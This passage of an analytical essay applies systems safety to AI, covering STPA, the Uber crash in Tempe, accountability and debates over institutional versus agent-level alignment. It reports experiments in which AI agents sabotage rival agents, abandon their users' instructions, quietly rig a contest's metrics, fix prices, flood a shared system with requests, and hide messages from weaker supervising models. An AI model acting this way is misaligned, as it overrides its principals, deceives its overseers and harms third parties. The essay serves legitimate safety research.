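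Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at lower cost. They advocate the method, and their handbook leaves out most references, so readers can't easily check this claim. Finding more possible causes is also only indirect evidence that a method prevents accidents.

### What the method has found in AI systems

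*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published case to the booking agent, a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. Listing events and sending emails are each harmless by themselves.

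Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA by asking what each affected person values and then treating its opposite as a loss. The user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting value hearing about changes promptly. The researchers turned the two resulting requirements into rules precise enough for software to enforce. One stops emails from carrying private details to people outside the event. The other requires an email to every participant after each change. Software outside the agent would check each action before it happened and ask the user only about doubtful cases.

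They then built a formal model of this arrangement and had a program search all possible sequences of actions up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result so far applies only to the model, not to a working agent, and it depends on private data being labeled correctly. If a calendar labels the clinic appointment "public", the rule will not stop the agent from sharing it.

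Other researchers have used STPA to study loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or correct an AI system. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) points out that a system may become hazardous even if every AI in it operates exactly as trained.

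*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. An analyst can easily write such a constraint by reversing the statement of the hazard, but enforcing it requires good feedback about what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Dobbe reviews, concluded in 2025 that capabilities were still hard to estimate reliably.

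STPA also needs some adjustment for AI, because its steps fit machines whose parts engineers designed for known purposes. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets those steps for systems that learn their behaviour by trial and reward. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to AI tools that carry out hazard analyses. The hazards it found included unlogged calls to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. Both came from the software around the model, so a better model would not have removed them.

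Dobbe draws a much stronger conclusion, that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can judge software to be safe without knowing where people will use it. This is right about guarantees of safety, but it goes too far if it means that we can learn little about safety from a model's own properties. An agent that misreports what it has done weakens the feedback in any system that uses it, so a hospital has good reason to prefer an honest agent even before it has mapped its own system.

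### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the fullest account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB found no mechanical defect that mattered, and the driving system had reported no sensor failure.

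The software detected Herzberg in good time but never worked out what she was.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
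| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Began to slow the car gently and sounded an alert |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman steadily crossing the road, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It therefore kept treating her as an object that had only just appeared.

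Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The human operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but the software gave no warning when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed to slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

Removing the delay would not have been enough to prevent the collision. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so even if the car had immediately started braking as hard as its settings allowed, a rough calculation gives an impact at about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, and the same maximum braking, the figure falls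 to about 23 mph. Earlier recognition would have helped most. Uber said that its later software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Investigators found that if she had been watching, she would have had a clear view of Herzberg throughout and probably enough time to avoid her or at least reduce the harm. They named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

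They listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched these off during tests. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had also carried a second person, who monitored its path on a laptop and made notes. Uber then merged the two jobs and gave the operator a tablet that made the note-taking simpler. This left nobody else in the car to notice if the operator stopped paying attention.

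A camera filmed the operator, so Uber could have noticed the problem from outside the car, but it rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban in the eleven months to February 2018, which was evidence of the problem. Its self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety.

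At the time, companies could choose whether to send a safety assessment to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Arizona did not require them to apply for approval with a plan for managing the risks. The NTSB also listed the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The case supports Leveson's view only in part. The operator was not doing her job, and the older view would treat her as the part that failed. But people who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of this complacency. Because the design depended on her constant attention, Uber needed a way to detect when it lapsed, and it had the camera but made little use of the feedback.

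Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that disasters often happen this way, with some people knowing about the danger and the organisation failing to act on it. Their examples include the Challenger space shuttle and the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured hospital patients in the 1980s. Such histories may make warnings look clearer than they were at the time, because projects that ignored similar warnings and had no accident are rarely investigated. In Tempe, though, the company had already dismissed nine operators for using their phones, so hindsight does little to excuse its failure to act.

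### Accountability, traceability, penalty and blame

By law, the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, so its report explains what contributed to the crash but not who had to answer for it. Accountability is a relation in which one party may call on another to explain and answer for what it did. Chopra and Singh distinguish it from three things people often confuse with it.

Traceability means being able to find out who did what. If a hacker steals a patient's records from a hospital, the hospital is still accountable to the patient, even if nobody can trace the theft. Tracing an action may also lead to the wrong person. If Alice gets Bob to break a rule for her, a perfect log will show only Bob's action, but Alice is still accountable. Similarly, a log of everything the booking agent did would not identify who was accountable for the missing link with the clinic.

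Paying a penalty is different from giving an account. Suppose the nurse who gives a controlled drug without a prescription stands to lose a bonus. If that were all accountability meant, the nurse could give up the bonus and refuse to explain, and the rule would become "don't give the drug, or else pay". Even if the nurse is sure that nobody will punish an action that saved a patient's life, and may even win praise for it, the nurse still has to explain what happened to the drug.

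Blame is a judgement that someone may reach after hearing the account. In the example of the biased mortgage algorithm, the regulator finds no negligence and no sign that the lender foresaw the result, so it does not blame the lender. But the lender still has to answer the regulator's questions.

The aftermath of Tempe includes an example of answering without blame or penalty. In December 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations to NHTSA and asked for a response within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) met the deadline, replying on 6 March.

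Blame is especially hard to assign when AI is involved. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) distinguishes three sources of unintended harm: lack of care, ignorance that nobody could reasonably have avoided, and events that were still undecided when the designers did their work. He argues that the last two are more common with AI, because adaptive systems can develop in ways their designers neither intended nor foresaw. Lack of care is the most obvious ground for blame. But whatever the source, a patient harmed by a hospital's AI system can reasonably ask the hospital for an explanation and a change that prevents the harm from happening again.

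### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. If the patient on blood thinners bleeds badly, the agent's developer might truthfully say that the booking was correct, the clinic that it followed its list, and the theatre manager that nobody had mentioned the clinic.

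The same problem can arise before any harm occurs. Leveson and Thomas warn that when two people or systems oversee the same process, each may assume the other will act. Knowledge can also be scattered; Kroll and colleagues note that before Challenger exploded, some people among the many teams at NASA and its contractors knew how the seal could fail.

Sometimes an organisation avoids the problem of many hands by blaming whoever was closest. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this the moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Dobbe sees a version of this in discussions of AI that focus on what users intended when a system malfunctions. Users usually can't foresee such malfunctions, but developers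 often can.

Suppose the hospital makes its theatre manager approve every change the agent proposes, on a screen that shows only the patient's name, the theatre and the new date. After an accident, the hospital can point to the manager's approval. But even a careful manager would have approved the change, because the screen showed nothing about medication. This suggests that a test for crumple zones is whether a competent person in that role could have prevented the harm with the time and information available.

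The Tempe operator does not fully meet this test, because an attentive person probably could have prevented the death or reduced the harm. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed her distraction. A prosecutor decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some blame, but it is harder to justify charging only her.

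### Whether a wider analysis lets everyone off

A critic could object that system safety makes the problem of many hands worse. The more causes an investigation finds, the smaller each person's share of the responsibility looks, and a company can describe its own negligence as a property of a complex system. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume in general that the people operating a system were acting in good faith and using their best judgement, but that assumption fits poorly when an operator was watching television.

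Explaining an accident and deciding who answers for it are separate tasks. Investigators need to find every cause that somebody could change, including those for which nobody is to blame. After the Tempe crash, for instance, the city replaced a brick pattern on the central reservation that had looked like a footpath, which was sensible whether or not anyone was at fault for the bricks. US law separates the two tasks by barring NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Witnesses may also speak more openly to investigators who are not looking for someone to punish.

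An organisation can decide in advance who will answer for harm by assigning that duty to a role. The hospital could announce that its medical director answers to patients for any harm from a booking, whatever the cause. Patients then don't have to work out whether the agent, the clinic or the manager was responsible. The director can demand an account from the developer and the clinic, and has a reason to look for missing links before anything goes wrong.

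This reply has limits. A court that divides the damages still has to decide how much each party contributed, so the two tasks can't be completely separate. Naming someone in advance can also create a new crumple zone if that person has no power over the system. At Uber, the head of operations had the duties of a safety manager on top of another job. Whoever answers for a hazard needs to receive the relevant feedback and have the authority to change or stop the system. In the hospital, that means a medical director who sees reports from both the clinic and the agent and can suspend the agent.

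Responsibility also has several parts, and filling a gap in one may leave gaps in others. Kudina and van de Poel describe work on automated driving in which Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish gaps in blameworthiness, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. For example, a guilty plea can settle part of the question of blame while the company still has no safety manager to help prevent further harm.

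### What the law assigns

In 2018, Arizona's traffic law clearly required drivers to take care to avoid pedestrians and banned them from watching television at the wheel. It did not require companies to show how they would keep their test operators attentive. The law was therefore much clearer about the operator's wrongdoing than about Uber's.

More recent law assigns duties to organisations by role. The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it in their work. Deployers of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agent for booking operating theatres may not count as high-risk.

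The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Organisations that use AI can also be liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

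These rules make it easier to identify who is accountable, but they don't cover every hazard that STPA can find. Dobbe argues that the AI Act relies heavily on product safety standards, and that these focus on technical measures and will never be enough by themselves. The booking agent could meet every such standard, and a patient might struggle to show that it was defective, because it booked a free theatre as it was supposed to. The fault was in the arrangement between the agent and the clinic, which only the hospital could see.

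## Whether the perspective adds to aligning individual agents

A more careful booking agent might have asked about blood thinners before it moved the operation to an earlier date. The hospital could therefore wonder whether to repair the link with its clinic or wait for a better agent. Most AI safety research has concentrated on better agents. It usually aims for agent-level alignment, which means making a single AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intended for it.

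The case for also designing the system has three premises:

1. An agent's effects depend on the system it joins.
2. Agents that each serve their principal well can still produce a bad joint result.
3. People can design roles, rules and interfaces, and these change the results.

If all three are true, it makes sense to design the system as well as the agent. This conclusion is modest because it doesn't settle how to divide effort between the two. It also depends on an unstated assumption that better agents alone would not achieve the same results with less effort. Most of the serious objections are to that assumption.

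### A good agent in any setting

Someone who trusts agent-level alignment can accept that settings differ and still expect a well-made agent to cope with all of them, just as a conscientious doctor who changes hospitals stays conscientious and learns the new rules.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives this objection some support. Anthropic set three copies of one of its Claude models to work on the same program. It told each copy to rewrite the program in a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. The agents soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or without a settlement.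 With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

The task was the same for every model, so the improvement came from the agents. But a truce could not give all three users what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language performed best, and the agents whose languages lost abandoned their instructions. That was a sensible way to stop fighting, but the agents made a decision that their users should have made. A rule about who chooses the language would probably have prevented the conflict, even with the older models.

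An agent can also do its job correctly and still cause harm because of the setting it works in. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites research on software that predicts where crime will occur. Police who go to an area observe more crime there, and the software learns from their reports and sends still more police. This loop can escalate even if the reports accurately reflect the crime rate wherever police are present. A very capable agent might notice the problem, but it would need data from places the police don't visit, and only the police force can arrange that.

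Even an instruction to behave safely can have opposite effects in different settings. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes 1,584 simulations of groups of agents in 16 languages. Raising the share of agents given this instruction improved the groups' behaviour in English but worsened it in Japanese. The reversal in Japanese occurred with only one of the three models. The instruction was also in the prompt, so agents with better training might not show the reversal.

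The premise still holds, because even an agent that adapts perfectly depends on its surroundings for information and authority. But the Mythos 5 result suggests that as agents improve, fewer problems will require rules.

### Agents that care about everyone

The two-roads example showed that faithful agents can leave everyone worse off, but agents that cared about everyone affected would have found the best split.

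Whether this refutes the second premise depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an agent serves its principal, the agents on the two roads were aligned and the premise is true. If an agent counts as aligned only when its actions turn out well for everybody, then by definition aligned agents can't produce a bad result. Großmann warns that under this second definition misalignment becomes a "catch-all explanation for failure", and recommends specifying the alignment target before looking at the outcome.

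A fairer version of the objection concerns agents that try to benefit everyone. Even these agents would need information that is often scattered among them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as in hiring or buying property. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Nothing in the task set the agents against one another, so the groups' errors came from how they shared and weighed information.

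They would also need agreed trade-offs. If a hospital has never decided whether a long wait can outweigh a more serious illness, two booking agents could keep moving each other's bookings even if both care equally about every patient.

Agents may also overlook some people. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe a mathematical result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. If a system keeps optimising only some of the things people care about, it will eventually sacrifice the rest. Hadfield-Menell applies this to people too, so that those the system leaves out end up worse off than before. The result assumes that the things people care about are independent of one another, so it may not hold where helping one group also helps another.

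Good intentions would therefore remove some of the harm, but they don't supply the missing facts or settle whose interests come first.

### What the experiments establish

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on teams of language-model agents. It compares single agents with teams on the same 12 tasks. In ten, an AI consultancy wrote a business plan, for instance to raise a regional bank's profits. Each of these tasks was based on a case in which a US agency had acted against a company. In the other two, AI programmers built software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views, and the other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

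A language model graded the plans for business value and for how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The software's ethics score depended on the share of false stories among its recommendations, or on how many sepsis cases it missed.

Teams built on Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy, single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. Human raters found a similar gap in a blind assessment of 74 plans.

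The transcripts suggest why. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and an agent busy with financial projections tended to leave ethics out. Agents that did raise concerns by email got little response, and their colleagues then stopped writing to them.

Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the newer Opus 4.5. The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1.

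| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Opus 4.5, the better model, nearly closed the ethics gap between single agents and teams in two of the three settings, which supports aligning individual agents first. In the news task, it behaved better both alone and in teams, but the gap stayed the same size. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two GPT models. One scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and the other had trouble following the instructions for sending emails.

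The Opus 4.1 teams served their clients better in ways that harmed other people, as we would expect from the second premise. But the agents also had a duty to follow the principles their developer had trained them on, and they neglected it. The study therefore shows that good individual behaviour can fail to carry over into a team, but not that a team can do harm when all its members behave well.

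A market experiment by Anthropic comes closer to the premise as stated. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those without any direct channel matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. This benefited their principals at their customers' expense. But a well-aligned agent would presumably refuse to fix prices, so this experiment doesn't settle the matter either.

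De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied a simpler kind of group. They repeatedly showed one agent the opinions of all the others and asked it to choose between two positions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of positions, the probability that an agent chose the position its model favoured was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½{1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}.

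Here *m* is the share of agents that hold the favoured position minus the share that hold the other, *β* measures the pull of the majority, and *h* is the model's own bias. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If the pull is strong and the bias weak, a group can get stuck on the position its model does not favour. With *β* = 2, for example, this can happen only if *h* is below about 0.27. If *h* is 0.2, then once more than about 72% of the agents hold the other position, it spreads to about 94% and stays there. If *h* is 0.3, the group always returns to the favoured position.

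This explains how 35 agents that never changed position could permanently shift a group of 50 others, even after the researchers removed the 35. But De Marzo and colleagues count a group as misaligned when it settles on the position its model does not favour, even if the switch is harmless, as it is with one of their pairs, cats and dogs.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) uses a more practical task, in which groups of agents decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. A minority of the agents always argued for the same decision. Alerts that a lone agent judged almost identically led to sharply different group decisions. Unlike the groups that got stuck, these groups fitted a model with only one stable state, so they should recover once the minority's pressure ends. Because the minority was hostile by design, the experiment is stronger evidence about manipulation than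 about groups whose agents all mean well.

Großmann reviews the studies by Shen and De Marzo along with two others, and notes that "none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before interacting". The second premise has been proved in theory, but these experiments have not demonstrated it with agents known to be aligned.

A sceptic can reply that an agent that behaves ethically alone but not in a team was never aligned. That may be right, but then nobody can establish that an agent is aligned without testing it in teams, so developers would have to study groups either way.

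### Rules for agents that can outwit them

The third premise looks weakest when agents are very capable, because they may evade the rules, gain control of them or act too fast for them to work. On evasion, Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which agents hid messages to one another in ordinary-looking text, and warn that more capable agents can learn to deceive weaker ones. Such deception is a problem for any institution that uses a cheaper, less capable model to supervise a more capable one.

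The programming contest contains a small example of capture. The agents had invented an institution that looked fair, but one of them was already skewing it in its own favor. That agent's task was to use the language Rust, and it proposed the contest because it expected Rust to win. It looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral, while reminding itself not to "be seen as metric shopping".

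Agents' speed is a separate difficulty. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with requests, making 2.4 million in one run to get 117 jobs accepted. Software can limit the rate of requests, but a human reviewer could not have kept up. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, doubts that today's governance and norms would be enough if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter.

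Rules can be useful even if agents sometimes get around them. In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) concedes that no institution eliminates self-interest, and aims more realistically to make misalignment "costly, detectable, and correctable". Some controls also work without the agent's cooperation. In *Artificial Organisations* (2026), software restricts what each agent can see, so an agent checking another's work has different information. The checking agent classified 52% of the documents it reviewed as fabricated, which led to revisions. The checker did raise objections, but this figure doesn't measure how often they were correct.

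But not every structure helps. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of their consultancy, with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, and the ethics gap did not depend strongly on any of these. Simple forms of review did not close the gap either. Their programming teams had reviewers, but the reviewers mostly ran existing tests and approved the work. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game, assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad in every case.

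In these experiments, using a better model often helped more than changing the organisation chart. But the charts did not affect what an agent stood to gain from bad behaviour. The governance graph in the simulated market reduced that gain by imposing fines, and severe collusion became rare. The premise therefore seems true of only some rules, and giving a hospital's agents job titles is unlikely to help much.

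### The charge of vagueness

Another complaint is that the socio-technical perspective is too broad to be proved wrong. Its supporters can attribute an agent's failure or success to how well its surroundings were designed, so the perspective doesn't predict which will happen.

The literature gives grounds for this complaint. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, lists 15 proposals under the headings of governance, understanding AI systems, and social impacts. They range from liability law and support for whistleblowers to interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. The agenda is useful, but it is hard to think of safety research that it would exclude. At the Stanford workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe, Shiri Dori-Hacohen presented a framework that scores the alignment between any two entities, from large molecules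 to the biosphere. Chai applies the word "institution" to the boundaries between modules inside a single AI system, which may involve no people.

A defender can answer that the perspective is a guide to what to examine, not a hypothesis. Its value then depends on the specific claims people derive from it, which can be wrong. For example, someone might have expected a flatter consultancy to close the ethics gap, but Shen and colleagues found that it did not. Curtis and colleagues want experiments on which kinds of public deliberation lead to robust agreement about AI, and some kinds will presumably fail.

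Anyone who blames the system for an outcome should be able to name a change to the agent's surroundings that would have altered that outcome with the same agent. If nobody can name such a change, blaming the system doesn't explain what happened. For the patient on blood thinners, the change is a rule that the clinic must confirm the new date.

"Alignment" has much the same problem. Valenzuela and Harding report that speakers at the workshop saw no consensus on what it means, and people who infer misalignment from any bad outcome also make a claim that can't be refuted. Since both sides can be vague, it makes more sense to ask both for more precise claims than to prefer one on these grounds.

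### Dangerous goals inside one system

A more serious worry is that the perspective draws effort away from the risk that a single powerful AI system will have dangerous goals. Supporters and critics of the perspective argued about this after a group in Prague published *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*. The group studies what it calls alignment interfaces, the boundaries between systems with different goals, such as an AI developer and its AI. It expects the problems at different boundaries to interact so strongly that researchers can't safely solve one and ignore the rest.

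Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, called this "a simply bad paradigm" in the comments. He argued that the boundary between developers and one AI was "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than any other, and that working on the political problems took mostly unrelated skills. In his view, nobody knows how to make progress on the technical problem, so people drift towards problems that look easier and then draw a diagram that connects the two.

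A defender of the group replied that AI will probably become powerful gradually. If so, the strongest system would still be weaker than the rest of the world combined, and people would have to deal with an ecosystem of AI systems in a political world that had already changed a great deal. Another commenter, who shared Yudkowsky's reaction, denied that gradual progress was the real point of disagreement.

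It does matter here, though, because roles and penalties would be of little use if one system could overpower everyone else before they had time to respond. Nobody would be left to enforce them. The case for designing institutions applies to agents that people can still constrain, and Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't cover a system that powerful.

However, institutions also affect whether anyone solves the technical problem before deploying a dangerous system. Krueger notes that a developer bears the cost of making AI safe, while everybody shares the benefit. Suppose a system would earn its developer a billion dollars but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, but these wouldn't reduce the developer's expected profit. Krueger adds that partial success in alignment can increase the danger, because a badly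 aligned system isn't worth deploying, but one that is useful and not yet trustworthy is very tempting to deploy.

People also disagree about how likely system-level catastrophes are. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction but "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". Competition drives the process, which would continue much as before if any one participant were replaced. An objector could ask why a company run by faithful AI would act against its shareholders. One answer is that each company might serve its shareholders well while the companies together used up something everybody needs.

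*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* responds to a related fear, that people will slowly lose influence as AI takes over their work and decisions. Its rough guess is that such risks are about a tenth as likely as catastrophes from misaligned AI or from an extreme concentration of power. It also argues that aligned AI could help people handle these problems, and that handing decisions to it might go very well.

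Even if that guess is right, it doesn't settle where the next researcher should work. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is 10% and the chance of a systemic one is 1%. If an extra research programme could cut either the larger risk by a hundredth or the smaller, more neglected one by a fifth, the first option would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points and the second by 0.2. Nobody knows the real figures, and no source here measures whether socio-technical research has drawn people away from technical work.

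### Where researchers stand

Yudkowsky puts agent-level alignment first, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* leans the same way on the grounds that aligned AI is likely to help with the remaining problems. People who hold this view can still favour good institutions, but they doubt that institutions will make much difference unless the technical problem is solved.

A larger group treats institutions as a complement to aligning individual agents. Pierucci and colleagues want to change the payoffs that agents face, but write that their approach "complements RLHF", the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues take a similar position on agents that share finite resources in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*. Großmann, despite a much more hostile title, also wants technical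 alignment to "complement, rather than substitute for" political and institutional measures.

*Artificial Organisations* treats institutions as the main way to make AI systems reliable. It argues that human organisations become reliable through separation of duties and adversarial review, "not through perfecting individual character". The comparison is incomplete, because human organisations also select, train and sometimes dismiss their members. Shen and colleagues' results with Opus 4.5 suggest that the members' character matters a good deal. Chai also wants to rely mostly on structure, but accepts that correcting a model's behaviour through training is indispensable for now.

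Some critics would rather drop the word "alignment". Grietzer (2024), in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, objects to the idea that there is one alignment problem. People use the name for at least six problems: preventing a takeover by AI agents, understanding how AI reasons, making it reliable at the tasks people set, protecting human agency, teaching AI what people value, and achieving good long-term results for society. Anyone who calls one of these "the" alignment problem assumes, usually without argument, that solving it would solve the others.

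Grietzer's list explains part of the disagreement. Yudkowsky is talking mainly about takeover, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are talking about how groups of agents behave, so both could be right about their own problem. They would still disagree about which problem deserves more effort. Grietzer wants work on both technical safety and institutional reform, and admits that reform depends partly on technical safety. People need at least minimal control over an AI system for a company to pass its profit motive on to it, or for a better-designed company to pass on something better.
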